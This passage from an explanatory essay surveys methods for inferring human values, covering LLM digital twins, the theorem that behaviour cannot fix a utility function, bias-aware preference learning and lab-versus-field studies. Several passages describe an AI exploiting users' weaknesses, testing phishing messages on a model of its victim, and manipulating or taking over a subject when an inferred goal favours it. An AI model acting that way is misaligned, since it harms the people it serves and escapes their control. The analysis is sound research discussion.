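| I enjoy queueing | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| I like loud music | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Across questions, the model's answers have a correlation of 0.99 with Ben's and 0.94 with Chloe's, because they reflect general preferences, such as liking honesty more than queues. The model gives the same answers for both people, so comparing people on each question separately would show that it captures nothing about how Ben differs from Chloe, which an imitator of one particular person needs to get right.

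The twins' errors explain only part of the shortfall. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), a later test on the Twin-2K data, notes that people's answers are noisy and depend on context, so the correlation reflects how predictable people are as well as how good the model is. Suppose the answers to a question on two occasions have a correlation of 0.5. A model that knew each person's typical answer perfectly would reach only about 0.7, the square root of 0.5, though that is still far above 0.20.

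Familiar questions probably inflate some results as well. Language models are trained on accounts of famous psychology experiments, so they can reproduce the published result without any information about the person being simulated. In one of the new studies, the twins did not show the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option is already selected. But they showed it strongly when the researchers used a classic version of the experiment.

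Park and colleagues' newer results are better. With interviews and surveys, their simulated people agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a model given no personal information 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues found the opposite, with twins closer to the generic model than to their humans. Claude Opus 5.5 may partly explain the difference, but Park and colleagues' task was also easier in one respect. They removed the questions they were testing, along with close duplicates, but still gave the model many other answers from the same survey. Someone's opinion about one government institution is a good clue to their opinion about another. The 19 new studies are a better test for an imitator that has to act in situations the recording never covered, and the twins did badly on them.

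### Mistakes that the model should copy

An accurate imitation of the recorded person also reproduces their mistakes, and the method doesn't include centuries of reflection that could reveal them. The designers can't simply remove the mistakes, because they would first have to distinguish them from the person's values.

Current twins have almost the reverse problem. Peng and colleagues found that they tended to answer correctly when a question had a correct answer, and chose the more sophisticated option where the people they modeled often didn't. In the economic games run by Park and colleagues, the simulated players' choices were closer on average than people's to the ones that earn the most money, which in the dictator game means keeping everything. Someone who gives half the money to a stranger hasn't miscalculated, so a model that "corrects" this choice leaves out something the person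 cares about.

Extra training on other people's choices didn't solve this. The trained models' average error fell to 0.24, the lowest of any model in the study, but they contributed too much instead of too little and gave the same answer for almost everyone.

### Knowing someone's weaknesses

A model that does copy mistakes accurately brings its own danger. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000 and wants the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features related to what the user enjoys and five related to tricks that work on the user, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes it is

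e^(−*a* − *b*),

where *a* is the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *b* is the squared distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100*a* to the user, compared with 0 for doing something else. The tricks have no value to the user at all.

Suppose one video suits the user well (*a* = 0.05) but contains few of the right tricks (*b* = 0.6). The user finishes it 52% of the time and gains 5 from doing so. A second video suits the user less (*a* = 0.15) but has tricks that work (*b* = 0.05). The user finishes it 82% of the time and loses 5 from doing so. A system that optimizes only for finished videos will recommend the second.

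Across 150 simulated users, a system that knew both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish an average of about 77% of its videos and left them worse off by an average of about 2.4 a day. A system that always picked the video the user would like best got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off by about 3. Among systems designed only to get people to finish videos, one that started with knowledge of their preferences alone did less harm at first than one that started with knowledge of their weaknesses alone. Both got closer to the 2.4 loss as they learned the rest from what people watched.

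Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI with limited power is safest when it knows a lot about people's preferences, little about their policy, and even less about their irrationalities. An AI that knows only what someone wants has to offer them something, while one that knows only their weaknesses can only exploit them. This counts against imitation, because an imitator learns the policy. Gorman and Armstrong would rather have an AI learn values directly.

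The simulation is weak evidence for such a general conclusion because its design makes the tricks worthless to the user and gives the AI a different goal from the user's. An accurate imitation of a decent person has no such goal. But anyone with a copy of the imitation can try a thousand versions of a message on it and send the real person the one that works, much as the AI in the phishing example tests messages on its model of the victim.

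The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested would be of limited use for exploiting the people they imitate, because they are too rational and too much alike. Predictors built from screen recordings are more likely to be misused. LongNAP's notes about procrastination would be as useful to someone selling distractions as to an assistant. Shaikh and colleagues designed their user model to keep its statements on the user's own computer, but the year-long recording, including the webcam footage, goes to a commercial cloud service.

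## Whether recorded behaviour determines a utility function

An imitator only has to reproduce the subject's policy. To infer a utility function, an AI has to separate what the subject wants from how they go about getting it, and the recording doesn't show how to separate the two. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that every utility function is compatible with every policy. They also argue that choosing the simplest split doesn't identify the sensible one.

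### The theorem

In this model, the subject faces a set of situations and takes one action in each. A reward function *R* serves as the utility function and assigns each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

**Theorem.** For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

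Any reward function *R* is compatible with the policy π, because a planner *p* that returns π for every reward function returns it for *R*. Similarly, any planner that can produce π will produce it from some reward function.

The theorem doesn't mention a recording because Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, which is better than having a recording. More data can't help this observer, who can already predict every action.

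Researchers already knew about two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are best, just as the holiday utilities could run from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5. Watching an optimal agent in a single environment may not reveal which of two rewards it is pursuing, but watching it in enough different environments will. The new ambiguity comes from allowing the subject to make mistakes, and observations in different environments don't necessarily remove it.

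### A subject who always takes A

Suppose the terminal offers A or B, and the subject takes A every time. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, prefers A | Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Always errs, prefers B | Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Habit, no preference | Takes A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

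Suppose the subject chooses between A and B, and either prefers A, prefers B or likes them equally. A planner specifies which option to take in each of those three cases, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 combinations of planner and preference. A recording of the subject taking A rules out 12 combinations and leaves four for each preference. An observer who began with all 24 equally likely would therefore give each preference a one-third chance both before and after seeing the recording.

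If the terminal makes the same offer a thousand more times, the same 12 combinations remain. A new kind of offer, such as a choice between C and D, doesn't reveal the subject's preferences either. There are now nine possible combinations of preferences, and the subject's answer eliminates half of the remaining planners for each one. The observer learns a lot about how the subject would act, but all nine combinations are still equally likely.

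Asking the subject what they want only adds another action to the recording, and a person who gets everything wrong would presumably answer wrongly too. Most people would rightly dismiss the idea of such a person as absurd, but their reason for doing so wouldn't come from the recording.

Ignorance of the subject's reward function can lead to large losses. Suppose an AI has to choose between A and B on this subject's behalf, and the right option is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Choosing the wrong option loses 2, the largest loss possible. Whichever option the AI picks, some compatible reward function makes it the wrong one. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, half the maximum. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the AI follows, there is a reward function on which it loses at least half the largest possible loss.

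### Why the simplest split is no better

Christiano's definition uses a simplicity prior to find the right model of the subject, and one might hope that such a prior could also separate what the subject wants from how sensibly they pursue it. "Hungry, and fairly sensible about food" explains thousands of actions in a few words, whereas describing each action as a separate habit seems to take many more.

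But an absurd split can use the same short description. The three rows of the table generalise to any policy π:

- a planner that always returns π, paired with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that last reward function.

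Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs degenerate. An AI that adopted the first would have no preferences, and one that adopted the second would treat every mistake the subject made as a goal.

Their proof compares program lengths, with K again standing for the length of the shortest program.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes little code, so K(π) can't be much more than K(*p*, *R*).
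2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with a little more code, so the length of a degenerate pair can't be much more than K(π).
3. A degenerate pair is therefore at most *c* bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, where *c* depends on the programming language.

For example, suppose the shortest program for the subject's policy is a million bits long, running a planner takes 100 bits of code, and expressing a policy as a habit takes another 100. Any compatible pair must then have at least 999,900 bits, because a shorter pair would give a program for the policy of fewer than a million bits. The habit pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits, so no pair can be more than 200 bits shorter than it. If "hungry, and fairly sensible about food" is the best way to compress the subject's behaviour, the shortest program for the policy will already use that description, and the habit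 pair will contain that program.

This isn't quite enough to defeat the simplicity prior, under which a 200-bit advantage would be decisive. The prior would reject the sensible pair only if that pair were longer than the degenerate ones, which Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture. They argue that a sensible pair has to specify how biased the subject is in every situation. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the size of each such effect.

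People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When experimenters asked people for the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about lotteries, they gave different answers, and some changed theirs after hearing an argument. Specifying one sensible split therefore adds information that isn't in the policy. This makes the conjecture plausible, though nobody knows how many bits the extra information takes.

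The proof is more secure for a sensible pair and its exact opposite. The planner −*p* does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. The two minus signs in (−*p*, −*R*) cancel, so this pair produces the same policy as (*p*, *R*) and has almost the same length. If the signs add 10 bits, the sensible version is 1,024 times as probable under the prior, and no recording will change that ratio. But the ratio depends entirely on the programming language. Designers could choose a language in which the sensible pair takes a single character, but they would have to know the sensible pair first.

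Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. The longer version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers penalising running time as well as length. The second degenerate pair is slow because it runs the whole policy once for each action it considers, but a programmer can add a shortcut that runs the policy once and returns its answer. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to have similar complexity. This excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but it still allows a pair that treats the subject's behaviour as habit in half of all situations and as goal-directed in the other half.

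### A box labelled "utility"

Christiano made a related argument in a forum discussion about learning values from practically unlimited, perfect data. Another participant thought that solving the problem might take about 100 lines of mathematics. The designers would define a general model of an agent, with separate parts for its picture of the world and its utility function, then fit the model to human behaviour.

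Christiano agreed that the result would predict people very well, but doubted that the part labelled "utility function" would contain one. He argued that the simplest accurate model of a person represents the many particular effects that shape their behaviour, and that nothing makes it divide as the designers intended. The utility part could predict the person's next action and assign a high value to it. This is the second degenerate pair, and it fits real people better than a genuine utility function does, because a model of a perfect agent fits worse each time the person makes a mistake.

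The other participant wrote the model in four lines and conceded that its parts could substitute for each other. He suggested limiting the world model to roughly the complexity of the human cortex, and training it first on data in which nobody acts, so that it couldn't end up encoding the goals. Christiano expected this to get complicated. The other participant thought the full approach seemed to require reverse engineering the brain.

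They did agree that, in the easier case of an Atari game, an AI watching experts play could probably infer that the experts want a high score, and then play better than an AI that only imitated them. Christiano pointed out that the AI would have to give the data fairly little weight, so that it could dismiss some of the experts' moves as errors. That requires a strong prior about what people might want, which the designers have when the game shows a score on the screen.

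### Looking inside the subject

The division may exist in the subject's mind even if it isn't in the behaviour. The longer version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* has an example in which Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, and she decides to call.

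Alice may call in a poker hand because she wants Bob's money, or because she is attracted to him and hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but she calls either way. She is trying to win if she works out her chances from the cards and calls because they are above a half, and trying to lose if she judges her chances from Bob's confidence and calls because they are below a half.

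Inspecting Alice's algorithm would settle the question if the observer knew what its parts meant. A variable labelled "chance of winning" has that meaning only because a programmer gave it the label, and a brain has no labels. An observer who has only a log of inputs and outputs cannot inspect the algorithm at all. In practice most people would watch Alice play other hands, especially one where she had seen Bob's cards, but they would be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

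### Writing the mistakes into the model

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour have to make an assumption of this kind. A common one is that people choose well apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that many human errors are systematic. Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and a model could predict every cigarette correctly yet misjudge what this person values.

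Some researchers build particular errors into their model of how a person plans, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which makes people overvalue rewards that are close in time. In the simplest version, a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. A person then prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth $55 to them now. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because those are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 now. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

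Evans and colleagues imagine Alice walking to a vegetarian cafe past a donut shop. Let a donut be worth 10 when she eats it and −10 one step later, and let the cafe be worth 2 on arrival and 6 one step later. With these invented numbers, the discounted values are:

| Where Alice is | Donut shop | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the donuts and 5 from the cafe | 0.5 | 1.19 |
| At the donut shop, 2 steps from the cafe | 5 | 2.17 |

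One person sets out for a cafe but is tempted on the way and eats a donut, although the cafe is worth 8 to her in total and the donut nothing. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. An observer who assumes that both of them choose well would struggle to explain either route.

The program assigns a probability to each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise, based on how well the combination predicts the observed path. In one test, a person went to the donut shop two times out of three. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the cafe, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that they preferred donuts. The result favouring the cafe is fairly weak, but it is the opposite of what a simple count of visits would suggest.

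Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain Alice's and Beth's routes, and the explanations that people rated highest involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This supports the claim that the program reasons about others somewhat as people do. It doesn't show that the program or the people are right, since the people had no way to check what Alice wanted.

The approach also assumes that the designers' list of errors is complete. The forum post *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* warns that any bias missing from the list will end up in the inferred utility function, perhaps permanently. It suggests paying people to pursue simple, known goals under close observation, so that an AI could learn how people plan before inferring what they want. A sealed room would be a good place to do this.

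Suppose the terminal starts paying the subject £10 for each B, and the subject switches from A to B. Habit no longer explains their behaviour. The switch also rules out someone who wanted both B and the money but always chose wrongly, because they would have stayed with A. But someone who always chooses wrongly and hates money might have switched. The test works only if the experimenter can assume that the subject wants the £10, which is a very safe assumption about most people. According to the post, a complete model of human planning may also need more data than anyone could practically collect, perhaps tens of petabytes.

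PreDCA's scoring rule needs no list of biases, because it assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

### Goals and mistaken beliefs

False beliefs are a large class of errors that designers can't list in advance, and one method tries to make listing them unnecessary. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, have a person compare short clips of a robot at work. They model the score that the person gives a clip as

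*r*(first step) + … + *r*(last step) + *V*(final position).

The rewards *r* express the person's goals. *V* is how well the person expects things to go after the clip ends, so it also depends on their beliefs.

Suppose the person wants a robot on a grid to reach the treasure quickly. In one clip the robot takes a single step to the left, away from the treasure. If the person thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, they will like this clip. An AI that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, would conclude that the person wants the robot at the left edge. With a separate *V*, the AI can attribute the choice to what the person expects to happen next.

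The separation is easiest to see when two clips end in the same state. *V* is then the same for both and cancels out, so the choice depends on *r* alone. Suppose we show the patient who believes in homeopathy two clips that both end with a healthy person. In one, the person takes a homeopathic pill and is ill for a week. In the other, they take a conventional pill and recover overnight. If the patient chooses the second clip, they evidently care about being well, whatever they believe about pills.

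Marklund and Van Roy prove that their model recovers a person's goals even if the person's beliefs are wrong, as long as two axioms hold. The first is that a reward function can express the person's preferences over whole futures, and the second is that the person judges a clip by the future they imagine following it. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, the model recovered nearly the same rewards from two simulated people, only one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons, and learning was faster when the clips had a shared ending.

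The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the simulation tests the arithmetic more than the psychology. Marklund and Van Roy also note that the method relies on people seeing outcomes, and a log of someone's own actions may not show whether they got what they wanted. In a controlled setting, the designers can address this by showing the subject clips on the terminal. They would still have to assume that the subject usually picks the preferred clip. If the subject always picked the worse one, the designers would infer the reverse of the subject's goals.

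### Subjects who are still learning

A person new to a sealed room doesn't yet know what the buttons do or whether they like the food. Most methods treat the person's policy as fixed, so they would count early experiments as evidence of what the person likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer while the person is still learning.

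The first assumption is only that the subject learns well enough to have no regret in the long run, meaning that the gap between what the subject earns and what the best fixed choice would have earned, averaged over all the subject's choices, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the subject by always guessing that the subject's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the subject's by at most 1.

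The observer can't learn how much better the best option is. The proof uses a subject who always chooses A. This subject has no regret if A is worth 1 and every other option is worth 0, and also has none if all the options are equally good. Ruling out incompetence therefore eliminates only one of the three explanations in the table, and the observer still can't distinguish a strong preference from no preference.

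The second assumption is that the subject takes better options more often, but not always. Such a subject chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β*R*), where *R* is their current estimate of its reward and β measures how consistently they choose. If they eventually take A 73% of the time and B 27%, the difference in reward is

ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) ÷ β.

This is about 1 if β is 1, and about 0.5 if β is 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate can become accurate as the choices accumulate, if the subject's own estimates improve quickly enough and the subject tries every option at least once.

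A subject who sometimes picks the worse option therefore reveals more than one who never does. But the observer has to know β and assume that the slips follow this formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that the formula doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. They also point out that knowing only the best option may have little practical use, because an AI needs a reward function that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

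### Easy to predict, hard to measure

Even if someone never makes a mistake, knowing what they will choose is different from knowing how much they care. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study a subject who scores each option by adding up its attributes, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and picks the option with the higher total. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

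Suppose the subject chooses between pairs of flats, each scored from 0 to 1 for size and for quietness. The subject gives size a weight *w* and quietness a weight of 1 − *w*. If one flat in every pair is both bigger and quieter, the subject will always take that one. An observer will soon predict every choice correctly, but *w* could still be anything from 0 to 1. Ge and colleagues prove that, without noise, an observer can always learn to predict such choices from a modest number of examples. They use pairs like these to show that the weights may be impossible to recover from any amount of data.

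An imitator could work without the correct value of *w*, as long as future offers resemble the recorded ones. But an AI that maximises utility would create new options, and with a wrong value of *w* it might build enormous flats beside a motorway for someone who mostly wanted quiet.

The designers can narrow down *w* by choosing the questions. They can offer a big, noisy flat (size 1, quietness 0) against a small, quiet one (size 0, quietness 1). If the subject takes the big one, *w* is above 1/2. They can then reduce the big flat's size to 1/3, and if the subject still takes it, *w* is above 3/4. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions determine *w* to within about 0.001. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of attributes.

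Real subjects are less consistent. Ge and colleagues handle random errors by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer. The number of repetitions grows with 1/(*q* − ½)², where *q* is the chance of a correct answer when the options differ by about the smallest amount the designers need to distinguish. This factor is 100 if *q* is 0.6, and 10,000 if it is 0.51. The proof requires the answers to be independent, but a person asked the same question ten thousand times will probably remember their earlier answers.

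Errors can also provide information about the weights, even in lopsided pairs. If the designers know exactly how the chance of an error depends on the difference in utility, they can estimate that difference from how often the subject takes the smaller, noisier flat.

Uncertainty helps for a similar reason. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that when people make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, their preferences are easier to identify if the decisions are more uncertain. For example, suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20%. At exactly 20%, four healthy patients are treated for each sick one, so the doctor must think that missing an illness is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If every test were conclusive, the doctor would never face that trade-off, and a recording of perfect decisions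 wouldn't show how the doctor weighs the two errors. The paper extends the analysis to people who decide imperfectly, but by Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, any such result has to exclude some kinds of imperfection.

The same is true of choosing the questions. Suppose a subject's real weight on size is 0.7, but they always take the flat they like less. They will take the small flat in every round, and the estimate of *w* will fall towards zero. Offered the lopsided pair, they would take the flat that is both smaller and noisier, but designers would recognise the problem only if they already assumed that nobody wants such a flat.

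### Where the assumptions come from

Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative because they state what counts as acting reasonably or what a person is likely to want. People constantly infer each other's preferences and often agree, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. An AI could perhaps use these shared assumptions and learn the rest from data. This seems a reasonable hope for ordinary cases, such as whether someone prefers donuts, but it is less promising where people disagree about what is rational. Researchers have found that Americans and Indians give systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

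Small remaining doubts can also matter a lot once an AI acts on the inferred goal. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers an AI that can manipulate the subject into wanting something else. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that this would violate the subject's real goal, but gives a 1% chance to a reward function that the new behaviour would satisfy perfectly. Leaving the subject alone is worth 10. Turning them into an avid collector of bottle tops is worth 1,000 on the unlikely reward function and 5 on the likely one. The expected value of manipulation is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95, which is more than 10, so the AI manipulates the subject. If the subject makes mistakes, the AI has a reason to take over even if it is certain of their goal, because it could make them pursue that goal perfectly.

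## Whether behaviour in an artificial setting carries over to life outside it

If the designers accept that people mostly choose what they prefer, they can work out a utility function from someone's choices. They still need to know whether it describes the person outside the room where they measured it. Economists have argued about this since the first such experiments, in which people bet 5 cents at a time.

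### One person's utility, in cents

In early 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and a psychology student, Philip Nogee, had ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard bet on poker dice. Mosteller and Nogee wanted to know whether they could measure a person's utility in a laboratory and use it to predict what the person would do (*An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, 1951). Becker (1964) called the study perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility.

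Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes the procedure. Each subject got a dollar at the start of a session. An experimenter showed them a card with five numbers, such as 66431, and named a prize. The subject could refuse the bet or roll five dice. If the roll beat the card under the rules of poker, the subject won the prize, and otherwise they lost 5 cents. The experimenters also told them the odds.

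For each card, Mosteller and Nogee kept the odds fixed and varied the prize, because most people are more familiar with money than with probabilities. They offered the same bets many times, since people don't always give the same answer. A subject might take a bet one time in five when the prize is 12 cents, half the time at 15 cents and nearly always at 20. They treated the prize at which the subject took the bet half the time as the point of indifference.

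They set the utility of losing 5 cents at −1 and the utility of no change at 0. If a subject is indifferent to a one-in-three chance of winning 15 cents, the bet must be worth the same as refusing it:

⅓ × *u*(15¢) + ⅔ × (−1) = 0, so *u*(15¢) = 2.

Someone who cared only about their average winnings would be indifferent at 10 cents, so a subject who holds out for 15 is averse to risk. Seven cards with different odds gave seven points on each subject's curve:

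| Chance of winning | Utility of the prize at indifference | Prize that breaks even on average |
|---|---|---|
| 66.67% | 0.5 | 2.5¢ |
| 49.75% | 1 | 5¢ |
| 33.22% | 2 | 10¢ |
| 16.67% | 5 | 25¢ |
| 8.95% | 10 | 51¢ |
| 4.71% | 20 | $1.01 |
| 0.98% | 101 | $5.07 |

Mosteller and Nogee joined the points with straight lines. The students tended to avoid risk and the Guardsmen tended to seek it. One student chose so erratically that no curve fitted his choices.

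Mosteller and Nogee then tested the curves on harder bets with two cards and two prizes. Suppose a subject has a 20% chance of beating only the weaker card, for a prize with a utility of 2, and a 10% chance of beating both, for a prize with a utility of 5. Otherwise, the subject loses 1 unit of utility. The expected utility is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, so the subject should accept. The predictions were in the right general direction, but Mosteller and Nogee admitted that they were "not so good as might be hoped".

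This experiment tested whether the measurements transfer, but only from one dice game to a slightly more complicated one in the same laboratory. Supporters of expected utility theory, including Milton Friedman, found the results mildly encouraging. Critics called them inconclusive or doubted that they extended to more realistic situations.

Moscati points out that the curves may partly reflect the game itself. A subject who enjoys rolling dice will accept worse bets than their feelings about money would justify, so perhaps the Guardsmen were having more fun. The subjects may also have misjudged the odds. If someone treats a one-in-three chance as one in four, being indifferent at 15 cents means that 15 cents has a utility of 3, the same as it would for a person with no aversion to risk. Enjoyment of dice and misjudged poker odds are both poor guides to how the subject would choose a mortgage.

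### How well measures of risk-taking agree

If a laboratory task measures a person's attitude to risk, it should agree with other measures of that attitude. Frey and colleagues (2017) compared 39 risk measures in three classes. Behavioural measures record choices in tasks such as lotteries for money, frequency measures use people's reports of how often they do risky things, and propensity measures use their reports of how willing they are to take risks. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* gives the average correlations from that study as 0.08 to 0.20 within a class and 0.03 to 0.13 between classes. A correlation of 0.1 means that one measure accounts for 1% of the variation in the other.

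Behavioural measures of risk preference are also considerably less stable over time than self-reports, according to *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (2025), which covers 358 measures. This weakens the case for trusting a log of choices more than a questionnaire.

More encouragingly, Frey and colleagues found in the same data a general tendency to take risks underlying the 39 measures. It accounted for 61% of the variance that their statistical model explained, according to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* reports that when about a hundred people took the tests again six months later, the tendency's reliability was 0.85, higher than that of any behavioural measure.

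Weak individual measures can add up to a strong one because their errors partly cancel out. If every pair of measures correlates at *r*, the averages of two separate sets of *n* measures correlate at

*nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.1 and *n* = 39, this is 0.81. A long and varied recording could therefore pin down someone's general attitude to risk quite well. But in the same simple model, the general attitude, even if known perfectly, would have a correlation of only about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) with any single measure. Most of what people do depends on the particular situation. The model that Frey and colleagues used needed seven further factors, for matters such as health, traffic and work. One of the seven was for lotteries with money prizes, the measure most like Mosteller and Nogee's dice.

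### Generosity in the laboratory and on the way out

A designer would probably care more about how the subject treats other people than how they gamble. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested whether people's behaviour in games that economists use to measure generosity, trust and cooperation predicts how they behave outside the laboratory.

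The experimenters recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, for three sessions in one week. In the second session, participants played seven games for real money. These included the dictator game, with £10 to share or keep, and the public good game, in which four players decide how much to put into a fund that the experimenters double and share out equally. The third session was an unrelated task about consumer products. Afterwards the experimenters paid each person £30, including plenty of coins, and sent them out one at a time. Outside, someone asked each participant to help with two large boxes, lend a phone, or donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

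Participants were fairly consistent across games. Two thirds of the correlations between game decisions were statistically significant, and some were above 0.4. That consistency mostly did not extend to behaviour in the field. LSE's *Carrying firewood*, a summary of the published study, reports that only one of 40 correlations between a game and a field situation was significant, when chance would produce about two. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

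The study rules out a strong general link more convincingly than a weak one. In the situation with the boxes, 88% of people helped, which left little variation to predict. Each field situation also had only 44 to 73 participants. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would be statistically significant only about one time in six. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez later found the same average correlation across earlier studies, but a correlation of that size accounts for only 2% of the variation in behaviour.

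Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, found a much better way to predict behaviour outside the lab. They started with an ordinary dictator game and changed it step by step to resemble a real request for a donation. A few days after playing, participants met a woman collecting for charity in a university square. Weeks later, they got an email about volunteering, and the researchers tracked how far each participant followed the links.

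| Version of the game | Correlation with donating in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Divide €5 with another participant | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Divide €5 with a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Same, but earn the money first by typing | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Same, but hand coins to a collector at the door | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement came from having people earn the money. The extra gain from the collector was too small to distinguish from chance. When the money was unearned, people who later gave nothing in the square had given the charity an average of €1.96 in the laboratory, so some of their generosity there seems to have come from not having earned the money.

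A correlation of 0.65 is remarkably high for two separate acts, though by the last version the laboratory game had become almost the same act as donating in the square. The game didn't predict volunteering, and donating in the square didn't predict interest in volunteering either, with a correlation of 0.02 among 366 people. This complicates the usual complaint about laboratories, because if one charitable act in ordinary life doesn't predict another, recording the subject in ordinary life wouldn't by itself solve the problem.

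Designers can therefore make a recording informative about one situation by copying that situation closely. This helps if they know which decisions the AI will face, but an AI that maximises an inferred utility function might create situations that nobody thought to copy. The digital twins that did badly on new studies had a similar problem.

### Swerving in virtual reality

Virtual reality lets researchers copy situations they couldn't ethically create. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane, and the driver used the arrow keys to choose which to hit. There were 17 obstacles, including objects, animals, adults, children and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Each driver made nine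 choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

The researchers fitted a model that gives each obstacle a single number, its "value of life". With four seconds to decide, a boy came out at 2.76 and a man at 2.12. Leaving aside any preference for a lane, the chance that a driver spares the boy is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(2.76 − 2.12)) = 65.5%.

The model predicted 91.6% of choices correctly at the slower speed. A model with a separate number for each pair of obstacles predicted only 89.3% of choices it hadn't seen, because it had too many numbers to fit. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that models like theirs are a viable way to make such decisions in self-driving cars.

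Many of the choices were easy, which makes the accuracy less impressive. A cruder model with five categories (empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups) scored 91.2%, so knowing which animal or which person stood in the road added almost nothing. There was little data on harder choices. Only five slow trials offered a man and a woman, and drivers hit the man in four of them, although the single-number model slightly favoured men. The researchers also left out three people whose choices went against the model more than half the time. Excluding them may be sensible if they misunderstood the task, but it would be a serious mistake if they had unusual values, which a recording of one person is supposed to capture.

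Sütfeld and colleagues pooled everyone's choices, so their model doesn't describe any one person. They kept sessions short because long ones in virtual reality can make people feel sick. Each driver made only nine choices, which is too few to estimate that driver's values for 17 obstacles.

When drivers had only one second to decide, accuracy fell to 80.8%. With one lane empty, they hit the obstacle in the other lane in 12.0% of trials, compared with 2.8% when they had four seconds. The range of the fitted values shrank by half. Sütfeld and colleagues couldn't tell whether hurried people have less definite preferences or press the wrong key more often. An AI that treated the fitted numbers as values would conclude that people in a hurry care half as much about the difference between a dog and a child.

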